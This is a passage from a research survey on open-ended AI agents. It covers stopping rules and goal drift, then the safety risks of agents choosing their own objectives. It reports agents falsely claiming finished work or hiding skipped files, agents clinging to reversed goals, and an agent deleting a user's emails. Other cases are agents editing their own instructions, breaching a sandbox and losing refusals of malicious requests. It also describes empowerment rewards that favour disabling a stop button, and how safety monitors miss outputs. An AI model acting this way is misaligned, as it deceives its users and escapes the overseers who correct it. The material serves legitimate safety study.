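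c = E[max(v − σ, 0)]

where c is the cost of opening the box, v is the prize and E is the average over the odds. If the searcher already has a prize worth σ, opening the box just breaks even. Weitzman's rule is to open the box with the highest reservation value first, and to stop once the best prize in hand is worth more than the reservation value of every closed box.

Suppose an experiment costs 1 and yields 10 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. Then 1 = 0.2 × (10 − σ), so σ = 5. If the agent already has a result worth 4, the experiment has a one in five chance of improving on it by 6, for an average gain of 1.2. This is more than the cost, so the agent should run it. If the agent already has a result worth 6, the average gain is only 0.8, so it should stop.

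The rule also determines what to try first. A safer experiment that costs 1 and yields 6 half the time makes an average profit of 2, compared with 1 for the risky one, but its reservation value is lower, at 4. An agent makes 2.6 on average if it starts with the risky experiment and 2.5 if it starts with the safe one. If the risky experiment fails, the agent can still fall back on the safe one.

If the agent can repeat the risky experiment with the same odds each time, it should continue until it succeeds, which takes five tries on average. Even twenty failures in a row would be no reason to stop, because the agent knows that the next try is as likely to succeed as the first.

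In open-ended work the agent doesn't know the odds of success, so each failure is evidence about them. Suppose the experiment either has a 20 percent chance of success each time or can't work at all. An agent that is 80 percent sure at the start that it can work should give up after seven failures, and one that is 95 percent sure should give up after 14. For a question nobody has studied, it is hard to say which starting belief is right. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) uses Weitzman's rule to decide how many answers a model should generate. The paper notes that no stopping rule can stay within a fixed distance of the best one for all possible odds.

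To apply the rule, an agent must also measure the computing it uses and the results it gets on the same scale of value. It is unclear how many hours of computing a minor theorem or a better last chapter is worth. The rule also counts only the one prize the searcher keeps, so, as *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) points out, it doesn't cover searches in which every prize matters. Research is usually such a search, because even a failed experiment can show which one to run next.

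### Quitting when progress fades

An agent that can't estimate its odds of success or the value of succeeding could stop when its learning progress fades. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's model supports this, because in it the chance of another breakthrough falls as more time passes since the last one. But the agent needs to know more than that chance to decide when to stop.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied recorded runs from two benchmarks that score an agent's work as it progresses. AutoLab gives agents 2 to 12 hours for research engineering tasks, and FrontierSWE gives them up to 20 hours for software projects. They compared runs by the same model on the same task at the same point in time. The longer a run had gone without improving, the less likely it was to improve in the next step, especially on FrontierSWE. However, a long wait did not make the next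 improvement smaller. The size of the improvement depended on how far the run's best score was below what other runs reached. When a run was 10 points behind the others, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE.

A stopping rule based on fading progress would have treated two runs alike when neither had improved for about a tenth of the time budget. The run with 65 points went on to gain 22.7 more, while the run with 91 points gained 1.0.

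An agent deciding whether to continue should multiply the chance of an improvement by its size. If a stalled run has a 5 percent chance per step of gaining 20 points, its expected gain is 1 point per step. A run that has just improved might have a 20 percent chance per step of gaining 2 points, for an expected gain of 0.4 points. If a step must gain at least half a point on average to be worthwhile, the agent should continue the stalled run and stop the other.

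Zheng and colleagues replayed the records to compare stopping rules. A rule based on headroom beat the best simple strategies by 5.9 points on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE, using half the time budget on average. When the same rule used time since the last improvement instead, it gained only 2.6 and 1.2 points. Even when an AutoLab run had gone 30 percent of its budget without improving, continuing it was 6.2 points better than giving the same time to a fresh run.

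Headroom is easy to estimate when other agents have tried the same task. An agent with a new research question has no such comparison, so it can't tell whether it is more like the run with 65 points or the one with 91. It could still consider how much an answer would be worth, and work longer without progress on important questions before stopping.

Creative work can also improve suddenly. In Anthropic's experiment, the ninth version of a website for a Dutch art museum was polished but close to what the engineer expected. For the tenth, the agent scrapped that design and built a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms. The engineer picked this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often sudden improvements happen.

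### How agents actually stop

Agents don't seem to follow any of these rules. In Zheng and colleagues' data, 66 percent of AutoLab runs ended because the agent stopped, typically with about two thirds of its time left. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score. The last submission before stopping was a new best only 26 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for other submissions in the same runs. Similar runs that continued gained another 4.8 points by the deadline. In the replays, starting a fresh run whenever an agent quit and keeping the best result raised scores by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE.

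Longer tasks make early stopping more common. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave five models business tasks of increasing length and looked at failed runs in which the agent had submitted a final answer. The share of these runs in which the agent had met less than a quarter of its goals and still had more than half of its tool calls left rose from 2.4 percent on the shortest tasks to 54 percent on the longest. One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its final answer after completing 11 of 81 required pages, with 90 percent of its tool calls unused. When asked to confirm in a neutral message, it submitted again without doing more work.

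Some agents may stop because they don't know what to do next. In Vasudevan and colleagues' simulated cases, 71 percent of incomplete runs ended because the agent declared the case finished. When the researchers gave two of the models a workable series of steps, the share of runs that met every requirement rose from 29.8 to 91.5 percent for one and from 44.0 to 97.2 percent for the other. Telling an agent to keep trying would probably help less if it doesn't know what else to try.

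The budget also affects these figures. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 minutes for each of 46 hard computing tasks. Of the unsuccessful runs, 79 percent ended because time ran out and only 19 percent because the agent stopped. All of these tasks had requirements or scores that let researchers recognise a premature stop. In open-ended work, it is harder to tell whether an agent stopped too soon, so these rates may not carry over.

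### Claiming to be finished

An agent that stops early often reports success. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 32 percent of clear claims of completion were false. The rate ranged from 12 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 70 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running 12 models to review file sets small enough to fit in the models' contexts. They counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file. Skipping files can be sensible, but the user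 needs to know about it.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that measures of an agent's uncertainty clearly separated failed from successful research runs near the end, but could not predict failure early on. Using confidence to decide whether to retry a finished task worked better than using it to interrupt a task in progress.

### Going in circles

Other agents keep working without making progress. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one exactly and returns the same result. In its example, an agent counting clusters of servers searched three times for an unvisited server. It never marked the server it found as visited, so each search returned the same one.

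*DeLoop* measures the loop rate, the share of runs with at least one such repeat. This rate rises with the length of the run, even if agents are no more likely to repeat any given step. If each step has a 1 percent chance of being a repeat, about 10 percent of ten-step runs contain one, compared with 63 percent of hundred-step runs. The share of repeated steps, which Dupty and colleagues measured for their household agents, is easier to compare across runs of different lengths.

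### Working past the context limit

A long project eventually produces more text than a model can read at once. One remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary so the same session can continue. Another is a reset, which clears the context and starts a new agent with a handoff file describing the state of the work and the next steps.

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a habit the company calls "context anxiety". Compaction alone didn't solve this, so the engineers used context resets. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the habit, and they dropped the resets.

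Liu and colleagues found that when a summary had removed information the agent needed, its first attempt at a step passed 77.2 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent when the information was still in the context. With further attempts, the figures rose to 89.8 and 91.8 percent. Agents could recover because the information was still available through their tools. A promising idea that appeared only in the deleted text would be harder to recover.

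Agents can also keep their plans in files. The conference organiser AI Engineer summarises a talk about how Anthropic did this for software. A first agent breaks a request, such as building a copy of the messaging program Slack, into a list of features, and flags record which ones pass their tests. There is also a progress file, a history of the code and a setup script. A later session can use these to find a feature that doesn't work yet and continue from there.

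In the system from Anthropic's post, one agent proposed what to build next and how to test it, and a second agent had to agree before the first wrote any code. One agreement, for a video game's level editor, had 27 criteria. These agreements provide a completion signal for each piece of work. Research is harder to divide up in advance, because early results may show that the plan was wrong. Stored plans can also preserve mistakes, as the island agents' notes preserved false beliefs. But an agent that is allowed to rewrite its plan can make the plan easier to finish.

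### Goal drift

Goal drift happens when an agent gradually departs from a goal it was given or had adopted. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two forms. The goal may be missing from the agent's later contexts, or it may still be there but the agent loses track of what it refers to. For example, an agent looking for errors in last year's data might stop looking for errors in the first case, or start looking for them in this year's data in the second.

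Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, the system prompt told the agent to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, while emails and news articles pressed for higher profits. The drift score was how much the share of the budget invested according to the agent's goal fell under this pressure. An agent that invested 80 percent that way without pressure and 60 percent with it would score 0.2.

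When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to reduce emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make a profit. A firmer prompt telling the agent that this was its only goal greatly reduced drift.

Returning to a goal after a detour was harder. In another test, agents had to pursue profit until the fund met a certain condition and then switch to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a detour of only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly in contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. Agents were more likely to keep old stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

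Distance from the original instruction doesn't seem to be the main cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with filler of the same length, drift was much lower. When they replaced the agent's replies with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

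In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Under pressure alone, these models kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 rounds. The researchers then put the history of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted into the models' context and had them take over from it. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift, and some other models recovered only partly. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the fund experiments. When the takeover followed a detour, most models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the stocks they had inherited.

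Some of this drift may be misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini did much better when the prompt stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Most models also recovered well in a similar test that involved ordering patients in an emergency room queue. The models are about a year old, so newer ones may inherit less drift. The finding still matters for resumed sessions, where one agent continues another's work. A handoff file with the goal and results, but not the full record of past actions, might pass on less drift.

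### Drift or a good reason to change

An agent that never changed its goal would also be a problem. When Menon and colleagues reversed the agent's goal in the system prompt partway through a run, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old one.

In research, new evidence often gives an agent a reason to change its goal. Suppose an agent is trying to explain why a drug shrinks tumours in mice and discovers that someone mislabelled the samples. It should first check whether the drug works at all. If it spends the rest of the project improving its charts because it has been making charts for the last fifty steps, it has drifted. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that no standard criterion yet exists for telling acceptable adaptation from drift.

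An observer could have the agent write down, before it starts, the goal's purpose and which findings would justify changing it. If the goal changes, the observer can check whether the agent announced the change and whether the evidence it cites predates the change. The agent's explanation alone isn't enough, because it may have come up with that explanation after changing the goal.

A better test would use two fresh copies of the agent. One copy gets the original goal and the new evidence, but no record of past actions. The other gets the goal and the record, but not the new evidence. If only the first copy changes the goal, the evidence probably explains the change. If only the second does, the agent is probably continuing a habit. In the mouse study, the first copy should choose to check the samples, while the second might carry on making charts. If both copies change the goal, or neither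 does, the test is inconclusive.

The copies share the original agent's training, so if the original tends to prefer easy questions, the first copy could abandon a hard one for the same bad reason. A person who knows what the work is for should therefore approve major changes. If the agent chose the goal itself, that person may have only the agent's initial record to judge by.

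## What can go wrong when an agent chooses its own objectives, and what limits the danger?

When an agent drifts from an assigned goal, an observer can compare what it does with what a person asked for. That comparison isn't available when the agent chooses its own goal, and the goal itself may be the problem. The support for arguments that this is dangerous ranges from a mathematical proof to one odd sentence in a training run.

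### Chosen ends and assigned tasks

An agent can do harm because it chose a bad goal, or while it pursues a goal that someone gave it. People often cite examples of the second as evidence of the first. *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) describes two incidents with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In one, the agent was working on a real email inbox with instructions to ask before acting. When its context filled up, the scaffold's summary left out that instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. This failure is serious, but it is closer to goal drift than to choosing a goal, because an agent that never set its own goals could have done the same.

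In the other incident, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing how it should behave. Nobody noticed for two weeks. This agent does seem to have changed its own criterion. But Sheth and colleagues report the incident secondhand and mention no harm beyond the changed behaviour. OpenClaw users can also install add-ons that let an agent edit its own prompts and memory without asking, so the user may have allowed it.

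Other evidence of harm from self-chosen ends is scarce. The agents that committed crimes in simulated towns were given many goals in their prompts. The island agents did choose their own activities, but in a sandbox with nobody to hurt. Even in a setting where harm was possible, a one-in-five chance of harm per run would still produce thirteen harmless runs in a row about 5 percent of the time. The lack of examples is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the case for danger has to rest mostly on arguments and on experiments about related problems.

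### Aims that come apart

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish the ideal objective (what a designer hopes to get), the explicit incentives (what the search rewards) and the agent incentives (what the resulting agent pursues). Suppose a designer wants useful scientific findings and builds a system that rewards surprising ones. An agent trained in it might come to prefer small, noisy studies, because these produce surprises most often. The system would then be rewarding findings the designer doesn't want, and the agent may keep preferring such studies even after the reward is gone.

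In ordinary training, the reward usually measures the aim directly, such as accuracy for an image classifier. In an open-ended search, the reward is a guess about what kind of pressure will eventually lead to something good, so there is more room for error. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that someone had set up biological evolution to produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution favoured whatever survived and reproduced, which has no obvious connection with that aim. Humans then acquired desires that tended to help with reproduction, such as hunger and sexual desire. Now people use birth control, and in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does.

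They see some good in this divergence. Love, justice and creativity would look inefficient to anyone who cared only about maximising reproduction, so much of what people value exists because humans departed from evolution's incentive. A designer might therefore want agents to develop aims beyond their reward, whereas most safety research tries to keep an agent's aims the same as those people specify.

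However, people judge the results of evolution by human standards, which are a product of the divergence. If agents outgrew their rewards in the same way, the outcome might look just as good to them but terrible to everyone else. Ecoffet and colleagues recognise that much depends on whether there are objective moral truths that any capable reasoner would tend to discover. Philosophers haven't settled that question, so it would be unwise to rely on such truths existing.

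The gap between aim and reward is well documented. Examples include the simulated cyclist that rode in circles and the proposer that wrote convoluted theorems. There is much less evidence that language agents acquire lasting aims of their own, since the habits of agents given no task could come from their notes and prompts.

One possible safeguard is to let people select among the results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and tamed foxes within 30 generations, so a search that isn't directed at human goals can still produce animals that people can shape afterwards. But Ecoffet and colleagues also point to the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest. The toads did great ecological damage and left the pest unaffected. In these examples, selection worked while people controlled the animals' breeding, but not once the animals were loose.

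Selection by people is also slow, so Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training models of human preferences to help, but such models can be misled. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* tested judges on 150 examples where length, formatting or tone could distract from quality. It reports that GPT-5.1 preferred the right answer only 54 percent of the time, or 75 percent when given explicit criteria. An agent that chose its goals to score well with this judge could exploit its many mistakes.

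Another way to limit the danger is to restrict the goals an agent can choose, without picking each one for it. Sigaud and colleagues compare this to guided play, in which a child picks what to do and an adult influences the choice. For a language agent, the influence can be as simple as a set of examples. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, each model that invented tasks without examples produced a narrow range that reflected its training. When the models started from human-written tasks, their proposals moved closer to those tasks and usually became more varied.

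Restricting goals works best when the goals form a short list, but a goal in ordinary language can be almost anything. Even a harmless goal doesn't guarantee harmless methods. An agent that decides to study prime numbers, for example, could take over other people's computers to do the calculations.

### Mistakes with no way back

Exploration can do irreversible harm. Much reinforcement learning research avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can always return to an earlier state. Without that assumption, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that one kind of thorough explorer, the asymptotically optimal agent, is almost certain to be killed or incapacitated.

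Their agent has one life, without restarts, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including one whose rules change over time. Let V*(h) be the highest expected future reward that any policy could achieve after a history h, and V^π(h) what the agent's own policy π achieves. Both are weighted averages, so a reward of 1 at every future step has a value of 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

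V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

with probability 1 as the history grows, in every such environment. In other words, it eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it is. An agent at the bottom of a pit only has to do as well as anyone could from there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, had shown that such an agent is possible in theory if it looks only a limited distance ahead.

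The 2020 theorem's one assumption about the real environment is that the agent's prospects never approach permanent maximal reward. Under that assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either is destroyed or loses every recurring opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent without any such opportunity has lost most of its power to act.

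The proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it presses a red button three times and never again. Imagine another environment that behaves like the real one until the fourth press, then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it never makes the fourth press in either. In the imagined environment, it therefore falls short of the best possible value by a fixed amount forever, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument applies after any finite number of presses, and to any sequence of actions that a computer could specify, so the agent must try each sequence infinitely often if the opportunity keeps coming up.

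If each press has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n presses is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows. If ε is one in a thousand, the agent has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand presses and a 0.7 percent chance of surviving five thousand. The theorem covers any event, so the red button could also release a toxin or erase a hospital's records.

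No language agent has such a guarantee, and current ones tend to explore too little. One of the researchers introduced the paper in a post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. A commenter objected that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so they don't need to explore so exhaustively. The researcher replied that more realistic uncertainty still forces a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than the theorem and doesn't establish how dangerous moderate exploration is.

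An agent that weighs the odds can decide to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. There is a 50 percent chance that this time never comes, and the discount factor is 0.9. At the start, the risky action has a 25 percent chance of already giving 1. Trying it once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent should choose the safe action from then on.

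How soon such an agent stops depends on its initial beliefs. The post notes that almost any behaviour is optimal under some set of beliefs, so an agent that weighs the odds won't necessarily be cautious. The post advises against exploration ("exploration isn't safe. Don't do it.") and says a person or some trusted system should explore instead.

Cohen and colleagues design an agent, called Mentee, that explores only by handing control to a mentor. It does so more often when it expects to learn more from the result. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. A mentor who only vetoed dangerous actions would interfere less, but might not recognise a complicated plan as dangerous. Mentee is protected from such a plan if the mentor would never have tried it. The drawback is that Mentee's discoveries have to start from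 what its mentor does, so the design is better suited to learning an established skill, such as surgery, than to investigating what nobody has tried.

Hughes and colleagues suggest borrowing other methods from safe exploration, such as penalties for large effects on the environment. These penalties would also discourage large effects that are good. Some methods instead allow only actions that the agent can probably undo. For example, a language agent could work on a copy of a database but would need permission to send an email, which can't be unsent. This restriction is sensible for ordinary computer work, but laboratory research often requires irreversible steps, such as using up a sample.

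A sandbox allows an agent more freedom, but it postpones some of the risk until the agent leaves. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term failures to occur when an agent moves from a simulation to the real world, which always differs from the simulation in some way. They suggest practising the move from one simulator to a more accurate one. They also propose a test in which a search algorithm must find as many new behaviours as possible for a robot without ever trying one that crashes it into a wall. This is hard because a search algorithm usually identifies bad behaviours by trying them.

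### Rewarding control

Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about its later states. It is a risky reward because it directly rewards control. If an agent has four actions that lead to four different states, its empowerment is 2 bits. If an overseer presses a stop button half the time before the action takes effect, the actions carry half as much information and empowerment falls to 1 bit. Disabling the button would double the agent's reward, so it has a reason to do so even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. For the same reason, it would gain from passwords, money and access to more machines.

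Agents with ordinary goals can have similar incentives, since most tasks are easier with more resources. But an agent rewarded for empowerment always has a use for more control, whereas one that only needs to book a flight has little use for it after booking. The argument also depends on the agent being able to foresee what disabling the button would do. The simulated creature that learned to walk and jump by keeping its options open had no overseer to resist, so its good behaviour is not evidence against the argument.

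A possible remedy is to reward the agent for increasing a person's empowerment instead of its own. Such an agent would open doors, explain how a machine works and avoid breaking things the person might need. It would also have a reason not to tamper with the stop button, since pressing it is one of the person's options.

That reason can be very weak. Empowerment grows with the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes, so if the person can already bring about 1,000 outcomes, the button adds only about 0.001 bits. An agent that removed the button and added two new flavours of coffee would increase the person's empowerment, because the formula gives every outcome equal weight regardless of how much the person cares about it.

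The formula also rewards keeping options open more than using them. Someone who wants to sell a house loses options by signing the contract, so an agent with this reward might obstruct the sale. The agent also needs to know which options the person can use, because a machine with a thousand unlabelled switches gives little control to someone who doesn't understand it. With more than one person, the agent has to decide whose control counts. If two people want different temperatures in the same room, giving one control of the thermostat takes it from the other. A designer could weight the options by what people want, but would then need to know what they want, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

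### Losing the habit of refusing

An agent that creates its own experience may also lose safe habits its developers trained into it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that arise without an attacker as an agent improves itself. They tested agents that updated their own weights, memory, tools or workflow.

In the memory experiment, an agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on real software bugs for three rounds and wrote down strategies that helped. Shao and colleagues then gave it requests for malicious code, with and without these notes in its context. In the workflow experiment, a search program spent 20 rounds improving the steps an agent followed to solve programming exercises. The table shows how the agents responded to malicious requests.

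| Agent | Requests refused | Requests carried out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before it had notes | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With notes | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With notes and a reminder to treat them only as references | 66.9% | 13.1% |
| Original workflow | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| Improved workflow | 5.6% | 83.1% |
| Improved workflow with a safety instruction | 13.1% | 77.5% |

The improved workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers independently and combined them. This made the agent better at programming but also gave it more chances to produce working malware. If each answer independently had a 54.4 percent chance of being harmful, at least one of the three would be harmful about 91 percent of the time. The combining step also tended to favour more detailed answers, which can be more harmful when the request is malicious.

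People assigned the tasks in both experiments, so neither shows what happens when an agent chooses its own tasks. Some of the effect of the notes may also come from filling the context with text about coding. The self-training experiments are more relevant. Shao and colleagues tested models trained by Absolute Zero, in which a model invents programming puzzles and solves them, and by another system that invents environments and planning tasks. All of these models responded less safely after training. When Shao and colleagues repeated Absolute Zero's training and tested two models every ten steps, the models' responses became gradually less safe over 200 steps.

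The Absolute Zero models are an imperfect test because they started as base models, which haven't been through the usual safety training, so their decline can't be a loss of that training. Part of it may come from becoming better at answering requests of any kind. The other system's decline is better evidence, because it started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had been through safety training. A computer-use agent that practised tasks based on its own recent failures also provides better evidence. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before this practice, but did neither afterwards.

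One safeguard is to filter the tasks that an agent proposes. Absolute Zero, for example, rejects programs that use certain risky packages. But a filter for harmful tasks would not have prevented the decline in safety that Shao and colleagues saw, because the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Additional safety training afterwards helped only a little, raising one model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent.

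Repeated safety tests are more promising, though their timing matters. In a simulated customer service job, an agent that saved its past cases behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then gave a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. Tests at rounds 50 and 100 would have left the collapse undetected for 40 rounds. Testing each change to the agent's memory or weights before it takes effect would be safer. Shao and colleagues recommend this, along with a log of every change, a way to restore earlier versions, and human review whenever an agent tries to change its basic goals. They consider these measures necessary but not sufficient.

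Safety also needs to be tested separately from ability. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* points out that self-training can amplify early biases in the tasks without immediately affecting benchmark scores. An agent could therefore appear to improve while becoming less safe.

Zhao and colleagues noticed a different warning sign in one of their Absolute Zero models, which had eight billion parameters. While working on its puzzles, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers call this an "uh-oh moment" and recommend research on safer training. The sentence is disturbing, but the model did nothing to act on it, and language models can reproduce such lines from fiction. It also isn't clear that inventing its own puzzles led the model to write the sentence, since no comparison shows how often it would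 write such things after training on puzzles made by people. But training rewarded only the format and the result, so nothing in the reward discouraged such reasoning.

### Testing what nobody can predict

Safety tests work best when the tester knows roughly what to expect. Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems make this impossible by definition. They use Hughes and colleagues' definition, in which an observer who stops learning today will always find some later output harder to predict. A system that designs molecules might produce a thousand harmless ones, pass a safety review and then produce a poison. Even if the expected harm from every reviewed output is acceptable, the expected harm from a later output may not be.

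This is a good argument against testing a system only once, but it doesn't show that the system will become dangerous, because surprising output can be harmless. AlphaGo's moves surprised the best human players, but it could only place stones on a board. Surprising behaviour is dangerous when an agent has the power to do harm, so limiting what the agent can do may be more useful than trying to predict its behaviour. Sheth and colleagues accept that the risk depends on the setting and would allow more freedom in art and games than in drug discovery.

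The other half of the definition is more encouraging, because an open-ended system must also be learnable: an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting it. Hughes and colleagues argue that if people can no longer understand what a system produces, it is no longer open-ended for them and is also less useful. They describe discovery as a process in which AI systems and people learn from each other, and the systems also build on one another's knowledge. Safety methods could be added at each of these steps. For example, a system could be required to explain its results to people before building on them, and to point out anything unexpected and important.

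The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Hughes and colleagues call for work on safety and open-endedness together, and warn that parts that are safe separately may interact badly. Sheth and colleagues want people to oversee these systems while they run, and say they do not want to restrict development broadly. It remains uncertain whether people can keep up. Given enough time, an observer may be able to learn from each output, but an agent can produce outputs much faster than anyone can study them.

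Sheth and colleagues suggest screening everything with monitors that need little compute and passing suspicious cases to more careful reviewers. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs a day, of which ten are dangerous, and the monitor flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 1 percent of the rest. Reviewers would get about 109 cases a day, which is manageable, but one dangerous output a day would get through. The miss rate would probably be higher for the most novel outputs, because they least resemble the examples used to develop the monitor. Another suggestion is to limit how much each output may differ from the last. This gives people more time to understand the changes, but many small changes can still add up to a dangerous output.

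Experiments can partly answer how unpredictable these systems are. Ecoffet and colleagues propose running a search for a while, copying it several times and measuring how far the copies diverge. The island study was similar, since all thirteen agents started from the same state. Someone who had watched the other twelve could have guessed that Agent 12 would build, climb or draw, but probably not that it would spend most of its time drawing. For safety, it may be enough to predict the range of behaviour, as long as everything in that range is acceptable.

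### A safe place to play

Cloos and colleagues, who ran the island study, propose that agents play only in suitable settings and strictly follow instructions elsewhere. They compare this to raising a child, and note that a self-driving car or a factory robot shouldn't improvise. They acknowledge that self-direction may conflict with following instructions, and that training an agent only to play could make it harder to control.

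Their study gives some evidence that an agent can switch from its own goals to assigned ones. After thirty hours of choosing their own activities, the agents worked on the goals they were given. But the agents had little reason to return to their own projects when assigned a goal on the island, such as building towers. A harder test would interrupt an agent in the middle of a project it had chosen and give it a dull task, while leaving it able to return to the unfinished project.

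The switch also didn't stop what the agents had learned from affecting their work. Agent 12's false belief about jumping, for example, kept it from climbing when an assigned task required it. In the misevolution experiments, notes about fixing bugs made an agent less likely to refuse malicious requests. People could catch a false belief by reading an agent's notes before it starts work, but they might not catch an effect like this drop in refusals, because the notes needn't mention anything harmful. It would be safer to let one copy of an agent play, then test a second copy with the first one's notes before giving it real work. If the notes cause problems, people can delete them. Problems are much harder to undo when play has changed the model's weights.

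The playground also has to be secure. Before the island had a sandbox, some agents got into its source code and other agents' runs. They may have been unable to tell that this was out of bounds, but an agent that explores freely will also explore the edges of its playground. An agent could also treat a real computer system as a game because it resembles one.

In open-ended research, it may be impossible to strictly separate play from work, because the user wants the agent to follow unexpected leads, which often requires real data and equipment. Permissions could then depend on the action instead of the setting. The agent could freely choose its questions, read and run simulations, but would need approval to spend money, contact people, start a physical experiment or change its own instructions. It could still waste time on a bad question, but it would need approval before it could do most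 kinds of lasting harm.
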